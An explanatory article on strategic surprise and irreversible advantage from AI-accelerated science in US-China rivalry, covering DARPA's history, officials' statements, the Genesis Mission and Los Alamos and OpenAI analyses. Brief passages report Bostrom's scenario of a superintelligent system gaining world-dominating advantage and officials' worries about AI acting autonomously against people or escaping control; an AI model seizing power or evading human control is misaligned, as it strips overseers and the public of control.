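# Strategic surprise and irreversible advantage from AI in great-power rivalry

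## What strategic surprise and irreversible advantage mean

Strategic surprise and irreversible advantage are ideas from the study of rivalry between states, and American officials, weapons scientists and their advisers now apply both to artificial intelligence. They are concerned with AI-accelerated science, in which AI systems propose, test or select ideas faster or more cheaply than people alone could. A state that did such research well might achieve strategic surprise by building a weapon, or a defence against weapons, that its rivals had not foreseen. It might also gain an irreversible advantage, a lead so large that its rivals could never catch up. The rivals are usually the United States and China.

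Strategic surprise and irreversible advantage are often mentioned in the same sentence. In November 2025, a paper written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, considered what would happen if AI sped up science while weapons still took decades to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warned that it might then be "impossible to stay ahead of an adversary's ability to create paths to defeat". This combines the claim that a rival may find a way to defeat American forces that their planners did not expect with the claim that the United States, once behind, could not get back in front. The paper attributes the difficulty of recovering to slow procurement (even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade), so a faster system would weaken the second claim.

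Strategic surprise and irreversible advantage can each occur without the other. The Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked Americans in October 1957, but the United States had a satellite in orbit less than four months later. A country can also build a lead without surprising anyone. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, cites China's growing lead in electric vehicles and renewable energy, which rests on production at a scale that anyone can observe. Evidence that a rival might surprise the United States is therefore not evidence that the United States could not recover.

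### Strategic and technological surprise

Scholars coined the term "strategic surprise" during the Cold War, when they feared an unexpected nuclear strike, and used it for surprise attacks. According to *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor set the pattern for that research. The meaning has since widened. In *Responding to Strategic Surprise*, a discussion draft for an Atlantic Council task force, Miller (2017) applied the term to any unanticipated development that erodes a government's strategic assumptions, undermines its existing policies and demands a response. In great-power rivalry, it means a rival's unexpected act or capability that upsets the assumptions on which a state's security rests.

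Some official usage is looser. The trade outlet FierceGovernmentIT reported that a 2015 study by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, treated strategic surprise as any event that could seriously harm the country and for which it has not properly prepared. Under that wording, even an event that everyone had forecast could qualify.

Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that a surprise becomes strategic partly because policymakers respond to it with a major change of course. Applying the label is therefore "a somewhat discretionary decision", and officials who declare a strategic surprise partly create it. Their example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese AI model released in 2025, which shocked the policy community in Washington but not most AI researchers, who had been reading the Chinese papers.

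Technological surprise is strategic surprise caused by a rival's new capability. A surprise attack differs because the attacker may use weapons the victim knows well and conceal only the time, place or intention. Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973 were surprise attacks. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 was a technological surprise because American intelligence had expected the Soviet bomb to come years later. The test helped to push the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. Some cases are harder to classify. In 1962, Washington knew about Soviet nuclear missiles but had not expected to find them in Cuba, within range of much of the United States. Improvised bombs in Iraq and cheap drones in Ukraine were new uses of old or civilian technology.

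The distinction matters for AI because the warnings mostly concern the rarest sort of case, a capability whose scientific basis the victim did not know. Langan Riekhof and Lin call surprise from revolutionary science rare, and think open publication has made it even less likely that a technology will appear without warning. They expect more trouble from unplanned uses of known technology. The Defense Science Board (2009) had reached a similar view in a study of what it called capability surprise. Its members described three ways an adversary could produce one: adopting new technology, fielding existing technology faster than expected, and using existing equipment in new ways. They wrote that it was not common for the United States to be simply unaware of the technology. Anyone who expects AI to produce such cases regularly may be right, but has to argue that AI will change this historical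 pattern.

### Causes of surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin judge that deception is the easiest way to achieve surprise. Russia disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as training exercises. But often the victim has the warning and dismisses it. American analysts saw the Communist build-up in South Vietnam before the Tet Offensive of 1968 but did not believe that a major attack would come during the holiday. Leaders busy with current events put off dealing with unlikely dangers, as they did with repeated warnings of a pandemic before Covid-19. Agencies also fail to pass information to one another, as American intelligence and law enforcement did before the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of legal and cultural barriers between them.

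False assumptions are another major cause of surprise. Observers of DeepSeek had assumed that progress always depends on better hardware, so they expected American restrictions on chip exports to hold Chinese developers back. The developers instead tailored their software closely to the chips they had, a decades-old technique that had fallen out of fashion as computing power got cheaper every year.

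An assumption can also lead analysts to see a threat that isn't there. In 2002 the US intelligence community assessed that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programmes, but American forces found no such programme after the invasion. Langan Riekhof and Lin also count this as a strategic surprise. The case is a useful counterpart to Pearl Harbor, because analysts who fear only missing a danger will overstate uncertain ones. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports, and it can happen in good faith.

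The Defense Science Board reviewed eighteen American cases of surprise, from Pearl Harbor to a Chinese anti-satellite weapon, and found that someone had foreseen the event in nearly every one. The forecast then disappeared among hundreds of others that looked equally plausible, or officials found it easier to accept the risk than to act. The Board called a surprise "known" when the evidence is clear but preparation is poor, and it named cyber attack, attacks in space and nuclear weapons as examples. It called a surprise "surprising" when the signs are faint and there are too many possibilities to pursue.

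The finding deserves some caution because, if enough predictions are made, a reviewer who knows the outcome can always find one that came true. The list also contains few cases like those that AI warnings describe. Only four of the eighteen arose mainly from technology that a rival state had newly mastered: Sputnik, quieter Soviet submarines, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the Chinese anti-satellite weapon. The Board recorded that the United States was prepared for the quieter submarines because it had anticipated the capability in general terms, even though it had missed the foreign technology that made the quieting possible. A state can evidently prepare for a class of threat without predicting the particular invention.

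Choosing the class is harder. The Defense Science Board (2019) later named ten areas that the Pentagon might regret neglecting by 2028, including undersea superiority, insider threats, the electrical grid and defence against autonomous systems. A companion study covered machine learning as a technology, but the ten areas did not include a rival using AI to speed up its whole scientific effort.

### Sputnik and the creation of DARPA

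The American government's standing response to technological surprise dates from Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* acknowledges that both superpowers were known to be working on satellites for an international scientific programme. But many Americans had never imagined that the Soviet Union would be first. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, recalled his shock at realising that another nation might achieve technological superiority over the United States.

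Sputnik was mainly a demonstration of technology, but Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, considers its consequences immense because it humiliated a superpower and set off the greatest technological competition in the history of national security. It also fed American fears of a "missile gap". On 7 February 1958, the United States created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA.

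DARPA's accounts of its original purpose differ slightly. An archived page, *Strategic Vision*, gives the first mission as preventing technological surprise and describes creating surprise for adversaries as a later addition. *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker* (2018), his testimony to a House subcommittee as DARPA's director, traces the mission to President Eisenhower's commitment that the United States would be the one to initiate such surprise. DARPA's official mission is now "to create and prevent technological surprise". Its fiscal year 2026 budget is $4.322 billion.

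A government that spends billions to surprise its rivals gives them the same reason to worry that Sputnik gave Americans. Official studies have tended to leave this out. When the Defense Science Board's 2015 report on strategic surprise became public, the Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board on Avoiding Strategic Surprise* criticised it for not addressing whether its recommendations could have unintended consequences or whether national policy might make surprise more or less likely.

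### Three meanings of an irreversible advantage

An irreversible advantage is a lead that the trailing state cannot later close or offset. Writers who warn of one may have any of at least three mechanisms in mind, and they do not always say which.

The losing state may be disarmed. Nuclear powers deter one another through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state that lost this ability could not answer a threat against its cities. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates the danger with submarines, which deter because they are hard to find. In its example, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so the field covers a century of progress by 2040. The tenfold figure is an assumption chosen for illustration, and Pruet and colleagues decline to predict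 dates. Pruet is also an author of the Los Alamos paper, so the two are not independent warnings. Disarmament would be permanent only if the winner prevented the loser from rearming.

The leader's gains may compound, because AI helps to design better chips and better AI, which speed up the next round of discovery and widen the lead. Advocates use the term "escape velocity" for the point at which such a lead sustains itself and rivals can no longer catch up. *Escape Velocity*, by Lin and Stewart, is a report on a workshop that the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group in Virginia, held with officials, national laboratories and technology companies.

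Compounding growth alone does not make a lead irreversible. Suppose two states each double their scientific capability every year, and one starts a year ahead. Their levels are 2 and 1, then 4 and 2, then 8 and 4. The gap doubles every year, but the follower stays one year behind. If both states follow the same path, steeper growth makes a year's delay produce a larger capability gap, but does not lengthen the delay. For the follower to fall further behind in time, the leader must have something the follower cannot get, such as far more computing power, or must actively slow the follower down.

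In the remaining mechanism, the leader uses a temporary lead to stop the rival from catching up. A state with a one-year advantage in cyber weapons might, for example, wreck its rival's data centres before the rival could defend them. Even a short lead can become permanent if the leader uses it this way. The prospect of such an attack also gives the trailing state a motive for preventive attack, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

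Evidence for one mechanism is not necessarily evidence for another. Better submarine detection would bear on whether a state could disarm a rival, but not on whether a lead compounds. Faster progress in AI research might make a year's lead more valuable without showing that the leader could disarm a rival or would dare to try.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the term "decisive strategic advantage" to the debate, defining it as superiority in technology and other resources great enough for its holder to dominate the world. Bostrom was thinking chiefly of a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than people, and of the project that built it. He doubted that past human restraint would be much of a guide to how the holder of such an advantage would act. *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of his argument in the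 magazine Dialogue Review, explains that people are wary of betting everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and that an artificial system might lack this caution.

Policy writers have since applied the idea to states instead of machines. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, much thinking about AI policy assumes that an actor with sufficiently more advanced AI could disempower every opponent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gathers examples from that literature, including missile defences good enough to undermine mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. It also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the view that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI were improving fast enough.

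Among great powers, decisive strategic advantage means superiority great enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that domination can require much more than the power to destroy, and that the holder may need to be safe from every existing and future attack.

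The definition doesn't require the advantage to last. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The early arsenal was small, and the monopoly may never have been enough to dictate terms to Moscow, but if it was decisive, that lasted only four years. An advantage can also last without being decisive. The United States has led Russia in conventional military technology since the end of the Cold War, but Russia has relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference and has kept its ability to refuse American demands. The Defense Science Board noted in 2009 that Russian policy allowed for using tactical nuclear weapons against an aggressor with superior conventional forces.

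A warning can therefore be right that an AI advantage would be decisive but wrong that it would be permanent. The distinction matters a lot in practice, because a state facing a brief period of weakness needs to get through it, by hardening its forces or by agreement, while a state facing permanent inferiority may conclude that it must win the race almost regardless of the consequences.

### Accelerationist policy and the positions in dispute

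That conclusion is one source of accelerationist policy, which puts the speed of AI development first and treats delay, including delay for safety, as the main danger. People with these priorities may be careful and sincere, since anyone who believed that second place was permanent would have a serious reason to hold them. Applying AI to research is not necessarily accelerationist. The Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, could be part of an accelerationist policy or of one that made room for delay.

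Accepting these warnings does not commit a government to one policy either. Langan Riekhof and Lin take technological surprise seriously, and most of their remedies concern preparation: teams that play the adversary, an official devil's advocate, and response plans rehearsed before a crisis. They want governments to use AI in this work, but they do not ask anyone to put the speed of AI development ahead of everything else.

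The debate has four positions. Some weapons scientists and officials think AI-accelerated science is likely to give a rival capabilities that nobody in Washington has foreseen. Advocates of escape velocity think a lead in AI could become irreversible, leaving a country that falls behind unable to catch up. Sceptics reply that leads erode through diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states and through an economy or armed force, and that nuclear deterrence will outlast any lead in AI. Critics say these warnings serve to justify accelerationist policy, and many add that racing makes the danger worse.

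## What officials in Washington and Beijing have said

At a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the AI race, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He suggested that America's large defence budget would not protect the country in that case, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit, an Indian business outlet, also quoted him ruling out a pause: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

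Bessent's immediate concern seems to have been data centres. The Straits Times linked his remarks to Americans who object to large data centres near their homes, and President Trump had warned in late August that this backlash risked giving China the upper hand. Bessent complained that the big technology companies had explained AI badly to the public. So he wanted to keep building rather than pause. He feared that China would get so far ahead that American weapons would no longer matter, and he extended the claim to Israel's Iron Dome missile defences. He does not explain in either report how a lead in AI would do this to a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

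On the same day, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government may have known. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is a cheap way to catch up. If the accusation is right, the Chinese companies were following American companies closely rather than pulling ahead of them.

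### The size of the American lead

Bessent had sounded more confident in April. At a Wall Street Journal event on the 14th, he said the United States led China by three to six months and dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up rapidly, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. He pointed to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company says is very good at finding weaknesses in software, and called it a step change. "You go from x to the 10th power to x to the 12th," he said, "and then it's very difficult to catch up."

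A big jump does not by itself stop a rival from making the same jump later. Bessent made a better argument at the same event about computing power, which a rival may be unable to match. He said the American share of the world's computing power had risen from the 30 per cent range to the 50 per cent range, and he cited unnamed studies that projected it would reach 70 or 80 per cent within a few years.

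In May, around Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, Bessent announced that the two governments would set up a protocol on AI best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. He said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead", according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. He repeated the point in June at the Economic Club of New York, where he described himself as one of the main officials on AI policy and called China getting ahead "the biggest risk to AI". Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that he ranked this risk above safety and job losses.

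Bessent's claim that an American lead of a few months brings China to the negotiating table is hard to reconcile with his warning that a Chinese lead would leave no day after tomorrow. He may mean that "pulling away" requires a lead of years, or some particular capability that a few months would not bring. But he gives no threshold in these remarks, so it is difficult to say what evidence would support or weaken the warning.

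Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put a similar view into written policy on 9 January 2026, when he signed the AI Acceleration Strategy. The strategy declared that speed wins and that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief. This position is very close to the definition of accelerationist policy, but the strategy covers the armed forces' own use of AI and does not set the pace for the whole industry.

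### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission, his administration's programme for AI-accelerated science, on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) opens by describing a "race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order does not name China, but *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the administration wants to restore American technological leadership against China in particular.

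The order requires the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform would connect the supercomputers of the department's national laboratories to commercial cloud computing, robotic laboratories and the federal government's scientific data. Researchers would use the data to train foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. AI agents would then use these models to explore possible designs, test hypotheses and direct experiments. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* page adds that the work should produce new, high-quality data for training further models.

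The order also gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges in fields including biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information and semiconductors. The department had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one of them.

The mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy made this promise in a press release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), but it does not appear in the order. The mission's director, Darío Gil, wants the national laboratories to do it in half that time, which would require growth of about 15 per cent a year instead of about 7 per cent.

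It may be hard to tell whether anyone has met the goal. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that Gil gave Congress several measures of success: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and how many scientists adopt the models. A laboratory could do well on all of these without making twice as many discoveries. The order sets a more demanding standard by requiring annual reports on measurable scientific advances and prototype technologies.

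Most of the examples on the department's public page are civilian, such as fusion reactors, a more reliable electricity grid and the search for dark matter. The national security examples are substitutes for scarce materials, faster manufacturing, and new alloys and polymers for defence and industry. The page doesn't mention an unforeseen weapon, though the department would be unlikely to announce one publicly. A week after the launch, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, asked for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security".

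### Gil's case for urgency

Gil, the Energy Department's Under Secretary for Science, spent 22 years at IBM Research. In *Under Secretary Gil’s Letter to the Community*, he told staff that the Genesis Mission would act "with an urgency that will feel deeply uncomfortable". He attributed this urgency to the speed of change in computing and to the scientific strength and investment of China, which he called "our most formidable competitor and adversary". He wrote that Genesis, unlike the Manhattan Project, cannot be a secret government programme, because private companies carry out two-thirds of American research and development and are building the largest AI supercomputers.

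He gave a more specific warning to the House Science Committee in December 2025. He said AI models already work 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, and that if an adversary changes its methods first, "they won't be 10% better. They'll be 1,000x better". He fears that a rival will do science much faster than the United States, and he wants money for computing and a field-by-field effort to prepare scientific data for AI.

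The factor of 1,000 is doubtful as a forecast about a whole country. If simulation takes up half the time of a weapons project and AI makes it a thousand times faster, the project still needs slightly more than half its original time, because building and testing take as long as before. Gil's own programme aims to double productivity over a decade, which is a surprisingly low target if a thousandfold gain is available to whichever country moves first. He may have meant only that a rival would be far ahead at particular calculations, which is more plausible and much less alarming.

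Gil is also the official whose reported remarks come closest to linking strategic surprise with irreversible advantage. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes him as speaking of "the opportunity for strategic surprise" and of things "beyond your ability to recover" at a CSIS event on 8 April 2026. The wording comes from a reporter and not an official transcript, so it is weak evidence. Liu presents it as part of an argument for keeping pace with competitors, but the "opportunity" could equally be one for the United States or for China, since DARPA's mission covers both creating strategic surprise and preventing it.

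### The threat assessment of March 2026

The American intelligence agencies have been more restrained. Each year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes their joint view of threats to the country. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, ODNI (2026) stresses prudence and setting priorities without underrating real threats. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) presented the findings to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March as the agencies' assessment, not her personal views.

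She called AI a "defining technology" and China the most capable competitor in it. According to The Cipher Brief, the written assessment also states that the Chinese government aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, interprets the assessment as a shift towards treating AI, quantum computing and advanced semiconductors as the main components of national power.

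Gabbard mostly described extensions of existing dangers. She expected AI to make cyber attacks faster and more effective, and said armed forces had already used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and streamline decisions. She also said it could help design weapons, which was her only reference to the military use of AI-accelerated science. She did not say that a country falling behind in AI could not recover. She used her strongest language about a technological lead for quantum computing, which she said would give early developers "an extraordinary technological advantage" in processing security information and breaking current encryption.

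Gabbard also said that the "secure nuclear deterrent continues to ensure safety in the homeland against strategic threats". This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's view that American defences would be useless if China took the lead in AI, although the two statements do not strictly conflict, because she was describing the present and he was imagining a future. But she also discussed future threats, and did not mention AI in that part of her statement. She projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and discussed Chinese and Russian delivery systems that could get past missile defences.

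In her one recommendation on AI, she said it was critical that people remain in charge of how it is used and of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Bessent ranks such concerns below the danger from China.

### Scientists and advisers

Much of the more detailed argument comes from people who do not speak for the government. The phrase "strategic surprise" appears in the paper by Generous and colleagues, who are scientists at Los Alamos, and in the paper by Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI, a company with an interest in the outcome. Lin and Stewart, the advisers who link the Genesis Mission to "escape velocity", complain that the United States has published lists rather than a national technology roadmap like China's.

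Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), but the commission's report is advice, not government policy. The commission concluded that China was quickly approaching dominance in biotechnology after making the field a priority for 20 years. It wanted action within three years and warned that falling behind would be "a setback from which we may never recover". This is a plainer claim of irreversible advantage than any that Gil or Gabbard made, but it concerns a whole industry in which AI is one cause of progress among several.

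### Chen Yixin and political security

In September 2026, China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine managed by the country's internet regulator, that adversaries' misuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". NDTV Profit called the article one of the clearest accounts so far of how the Chinese government assesses the dangers of AI.

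He listed first the threat to the Communist Party's control over what people in China believe. He said "hostile forces" could wage "cognitive warfare" by using deepfakes, AI-generated text and automated social media accounts to spread political rumours and stir up social divisions. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that he was concerned about convincing false material involving senior officials. He also expected foreign intelligence agencies to use AI to collect state data and trade secrets on a large scale.

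Chen's worries about cyber attacks and war are closer to American ones. He wrote that AI could find flaws in computer systems and create software to exploit them, and he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He pointed to the US-Israeli war with Iran as evidence of how quickly AI is changing sensing, targeting and military decisions.

He came closest to the idea of a lasting advantage when he discussed trade and industry. He warned that countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology, "monopolize" industry standards and build closed systems that others cannot inspect or copy. This resembles one of the three mechanisms of irreversible advantage, in which the leader denies others the means to catch up, but it relies on export controls and standards instead of sabotage. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced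 chips for years. But Chen does not say in either report that such a lead would be permanent.

Chen wanted tighter government oversight of AI. Mint describes a dual approach in which the Chinese government wants faster AI development to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, along with stricter control over the risks. Chen's article appeared the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and democracies to coordinate because AI capabilities were outpacing safeguards. Chen did not mention Amodei's proposal.

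### Other Chinese responses

The Chinese Foreign Ministry has focused on the American warnings themselves. Asked whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make international cooperation on AI regulation harder, according to Mint. In May he had called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to work together on development and governance. Bessent explained the same talks by saying that the United States was ahead, while Guo presented the two countries as equals, as a diplomat probably would whatever the real gap.

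Some Chinese scholars have also argued for cooperation. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection of essays from a Tsinghua University research centre, treat AI safety as something the two countries should not neglect. Since 2019, the centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The collection's introduction repeats Guo's language about human civilisation and common welfare almost word for word, so the collection is weak evidence that scholars hold these views independently of the government.

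Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, was much more combative, though he does not speak for the government. At a conference in Malaysia in September, he accused the United States of building AI into drones, missiles and everyday software in an attempt to dominate. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he said, according to NDTV Profit. He argued that China's hold on rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products require, would stop the United States from succeeding. If he is right, China could reverse an American lead by withholding these metals.

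Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, rejects the idea of a decisive breakthrough. He told a conference in Chengdu in January 2026 that AI competition was a marathon with a blurred finish line, and that the winner would be the country that spread AI most efficiently through its economy, whoever made the breakthroughs. Ma (2026) reported the speech in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* for the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Wu added that people will not use AI widely until they know how safe it is. Power companies and banks, for example, need to know how much damage an error could do and who would be responsible for it. On his account, safety work helps a country win, whereas accelerationists see it as a delay.

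### China's programme and the view of Genesis

Chinese officials were promoting AI-accelerated science more than two and a half years before Trump ordered the Genesis Mission. *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy* (Goodrich, 2026) reports that the mathematician E Weinan coined the term "AI for Science" in 2018 and that the first Chinese institute devoted to it opened in Beijing in 2021. The science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation launched a national initiative in March 2023. Ministry officials called the field "a new frontier of the global AI sector".

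Chinese officials and scientists give reasons similar to those heard in Washington. Xu Bo, director of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the initiative would make China's basic research more competitive. In February 2025 Gao Wen, the head of a state-backed AI laboratory, repeated Xi's description of AI as a strategic technology that would lead the current scientific revolution. A 2024 government plan for a national data centre on new materials promised to "build new global competitive advantages". These statements are mostly about industry and scientific standing, and none predicts a military surprise or a lead that nobody could close. Better materials would, however, also serve China's military and space programmes.

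Advocates in each country can cite the other's programme as a reason to expand their own. Xie Jianxin, a leading Chinese materials scientist, considers AI essential for gaining a strategic advantage in his field, and he credits the Materials Genome Initiative, an earlier American programme, with helping to draw attention to it. Goodrich uses China's progress to argue that the United States could lose the advantage if its own effort slows.

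A commentary on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, dismissed the comparison between the Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project as little more than "a political rallying point". It argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded in specific historical conditions, and that concentrating resources on one breakthrough does not suit AI. It also said that persuading government agencies, universities and rival companies to share their most valuable data would be difficult. Gil recognises part of this problem, saying that Genesis needs partnerships on a scale that the Manhattan Project did not.

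### Where the warnings match and where they differ

The officials' answers to three questions show how little some of them claim.

| Official | What event is feared? | Why could it not be undone? | What policy is wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent | China pulls away in AI and American defences no longer matter | Catching up is very difficult after a step change | No pause, and continued American leadership |
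| Gil | A rival uses AI to do science far faster | Some results may be beyond recovery, in a reporter's quotation | More computing power and better scientific data |
| Gabbard | AI strengthens cyber attacks, targeting and weapons design | No claim that it could not | Human control of AI |
| Chen | Foreign powers use AI against party rule, computer networks and Chinese industry | No claim reported, but he fears technology monopolies | Tighter government oversight |
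| Guo | Threat narratives and rivalry obstruct cooperation | No claim reported | Joint work on development and governance |

The two sides agree most closely about cyber attacks, and officials on both sides have cited the same model, Claude Mythos. Bessent praised it in April for keeping the United States ahead, days after he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about its cyber risks. Chen named it as a danger in September. Gabbard and Chen also both pointed to the use of AI in recent wars. These fears are based on capabilities that people can already observe and do not depend on forecasts of a runaway lead.

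American and Chinese officials differ most on political security. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the American assessment left out disinformation, which was at the top of Chen's list. Gabbard raised the possibility of machines acting against people's interests, whereas Chen, according to Mint, was more concerned with political security than with AI escaping human control. Officials in the two capitals can therefore mean quite different things when they call AI a threat to national security.

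Warnings that a loss could be permanent come mainly from American officials, probably because they are defending a lead and the fear of losing it for good helps them justify the cost. If China is behind, as Bessent says, Chinese officials would have little reason to tell their own scientists that a country in second place can never catch up. Their public silence is not good evidence of what Chinese military planners believe in private.

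Public American statements lend some support to Chinese fears of an American monopoly. The executive order names "technological dominance" among the aims of the Genesis Mission, and Gao promised to prevent such dominance. He expects rare earths to give China the means to do so, but one of the mission's national security projects is to find substitutes for critical materials and recover rare elements from waste.

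## The argument that AI-accelerated science will bring surprise

Bessent and Gil leave out most of the steps that would lead from better AI to a weapon nobody expected. Two papers give the fullest account of those steps, and the physicist Jason Pruet is an author of both. In March 2025 he was running the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos. The Los Alamos paper, which Generous and colleagues published that November, lists him as a guest scientist. By February 2026, when Pruet and colleagues published the OpenAI paper, he was working for OpenAI. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam presented him as a partner in a new effort to study how AI will change the world.

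Los Alamos and OpenAI already had close ties. According to insideHPC's *Los Alamos and OpenAI Partner on National Security* (2025), the laboratory planned to use OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer and to move the machine to a classified network for researchers from three weapons laboratories. Pruet and colleagues also interviewed three Los Alamos leaders, including the director. Because the two papers are not independent, their case has to be judged on its reasoning.

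### Two clocks

Weapons planners have to think decades ahead. The United States expects some of its major systems, such as the LGM-35A missile and the Columbia-class submarine, to serve until late in this century, so their planners had to estimate what science would allow an enemy to do in the 2070s.

Generous and colleagues describe this as keeping two clocks in step, one for the pace at which the United States develops its defences and one for the pace of science, which determines what an adversary could build. They expect AI to speed up science while procurement carries on much as before, so that a weapon could become obsolete early in its planned life. Planners would have far less to worry about if AI shortened the development of a submarine as much as it shortened the search for ways to detect one.

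They cite protein structures, weather simulation and new materials as evidence that science has already sped up. In these fields, they think an analyst extrapolating in 2010 or 2015 would have been wrong by decades. They also give a reason to expect further acceleration. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans studied how discoveries depend on which researchers know each other. For important materials innovations, they found that progress slowed by more than 50 per cent on average when the people who held the necessary ideas were several acquaintances apart, and in some cases the delay exceeded a decade. An AI system trained on the literature of every field does not need researchers to meet before it can combine their ideas.

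Generous and colleagues avoid predicting particular weapons. They argue that giving useful warning about a class of threats is often easier than working out how to create such a threat. The Defense Science Board's history of quieter Soviet submarines supports this claim, since the United States prepared for that capability without foreseeing the technology behind it. But a warning is hard to prove wrong if it doesn't specify a weapon or a date.

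### Cheap search and cheap checking

Governments organised military research knowing that a complex advance needed many kinds of expert, that work at the frontier of a field needed the best people, and that hardly anyone could afford to try ten thousand solutions to a hard problem. Generous and colleagues think some of these limits no longer hold and others soon won't. Their main example is a problem whose solution takes great expertise to find but very little money to check.

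They imagine half a dozen experts from different branches of mathematics looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much of today's encryption. At $20,000 a month each, the experts would cost $1.44 million a year, and a very efficient team might produce one promising idea in that time. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, the team's annual salaries would pay for 4.8 million attempts.

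A machine attempt is therefore worth making even if it is up to about 4.8 million times less likely to succeed than the team's. If the team's idea has a 1 per cent chance of working, the machine attempt needs a chance of only about one in 480 million. This is why Generous and colleagues speak of "scientific strip-mining" and think advantage may come to depend more on computing power and energy than on scarce experts.

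The result depends heavily on the cost of checking. Suppose every idea, whether from the machine or the team, needs a further test that costs *v* dollars. The machine attempt then pays only if its chance of success, divided by the team's, exceeds (0.30 + *v*) / (1,440,000 + *v*).

| Cost of a further test per idea | Chance a machine attempt needs, compared with the team's |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 4.8 million |
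| $1 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,440 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 15 |
| $1 million | 1 in 2.4 |

A $1 test removes more than three-quarters of the machine's advantage. If each idea needs a $1 million trial, the machine must be about two-fifths as likely to succeed as six experts working for a year. A sensible laboratory would first use simulations to discard most of the ideas, but that works only if the simulations are reliable.

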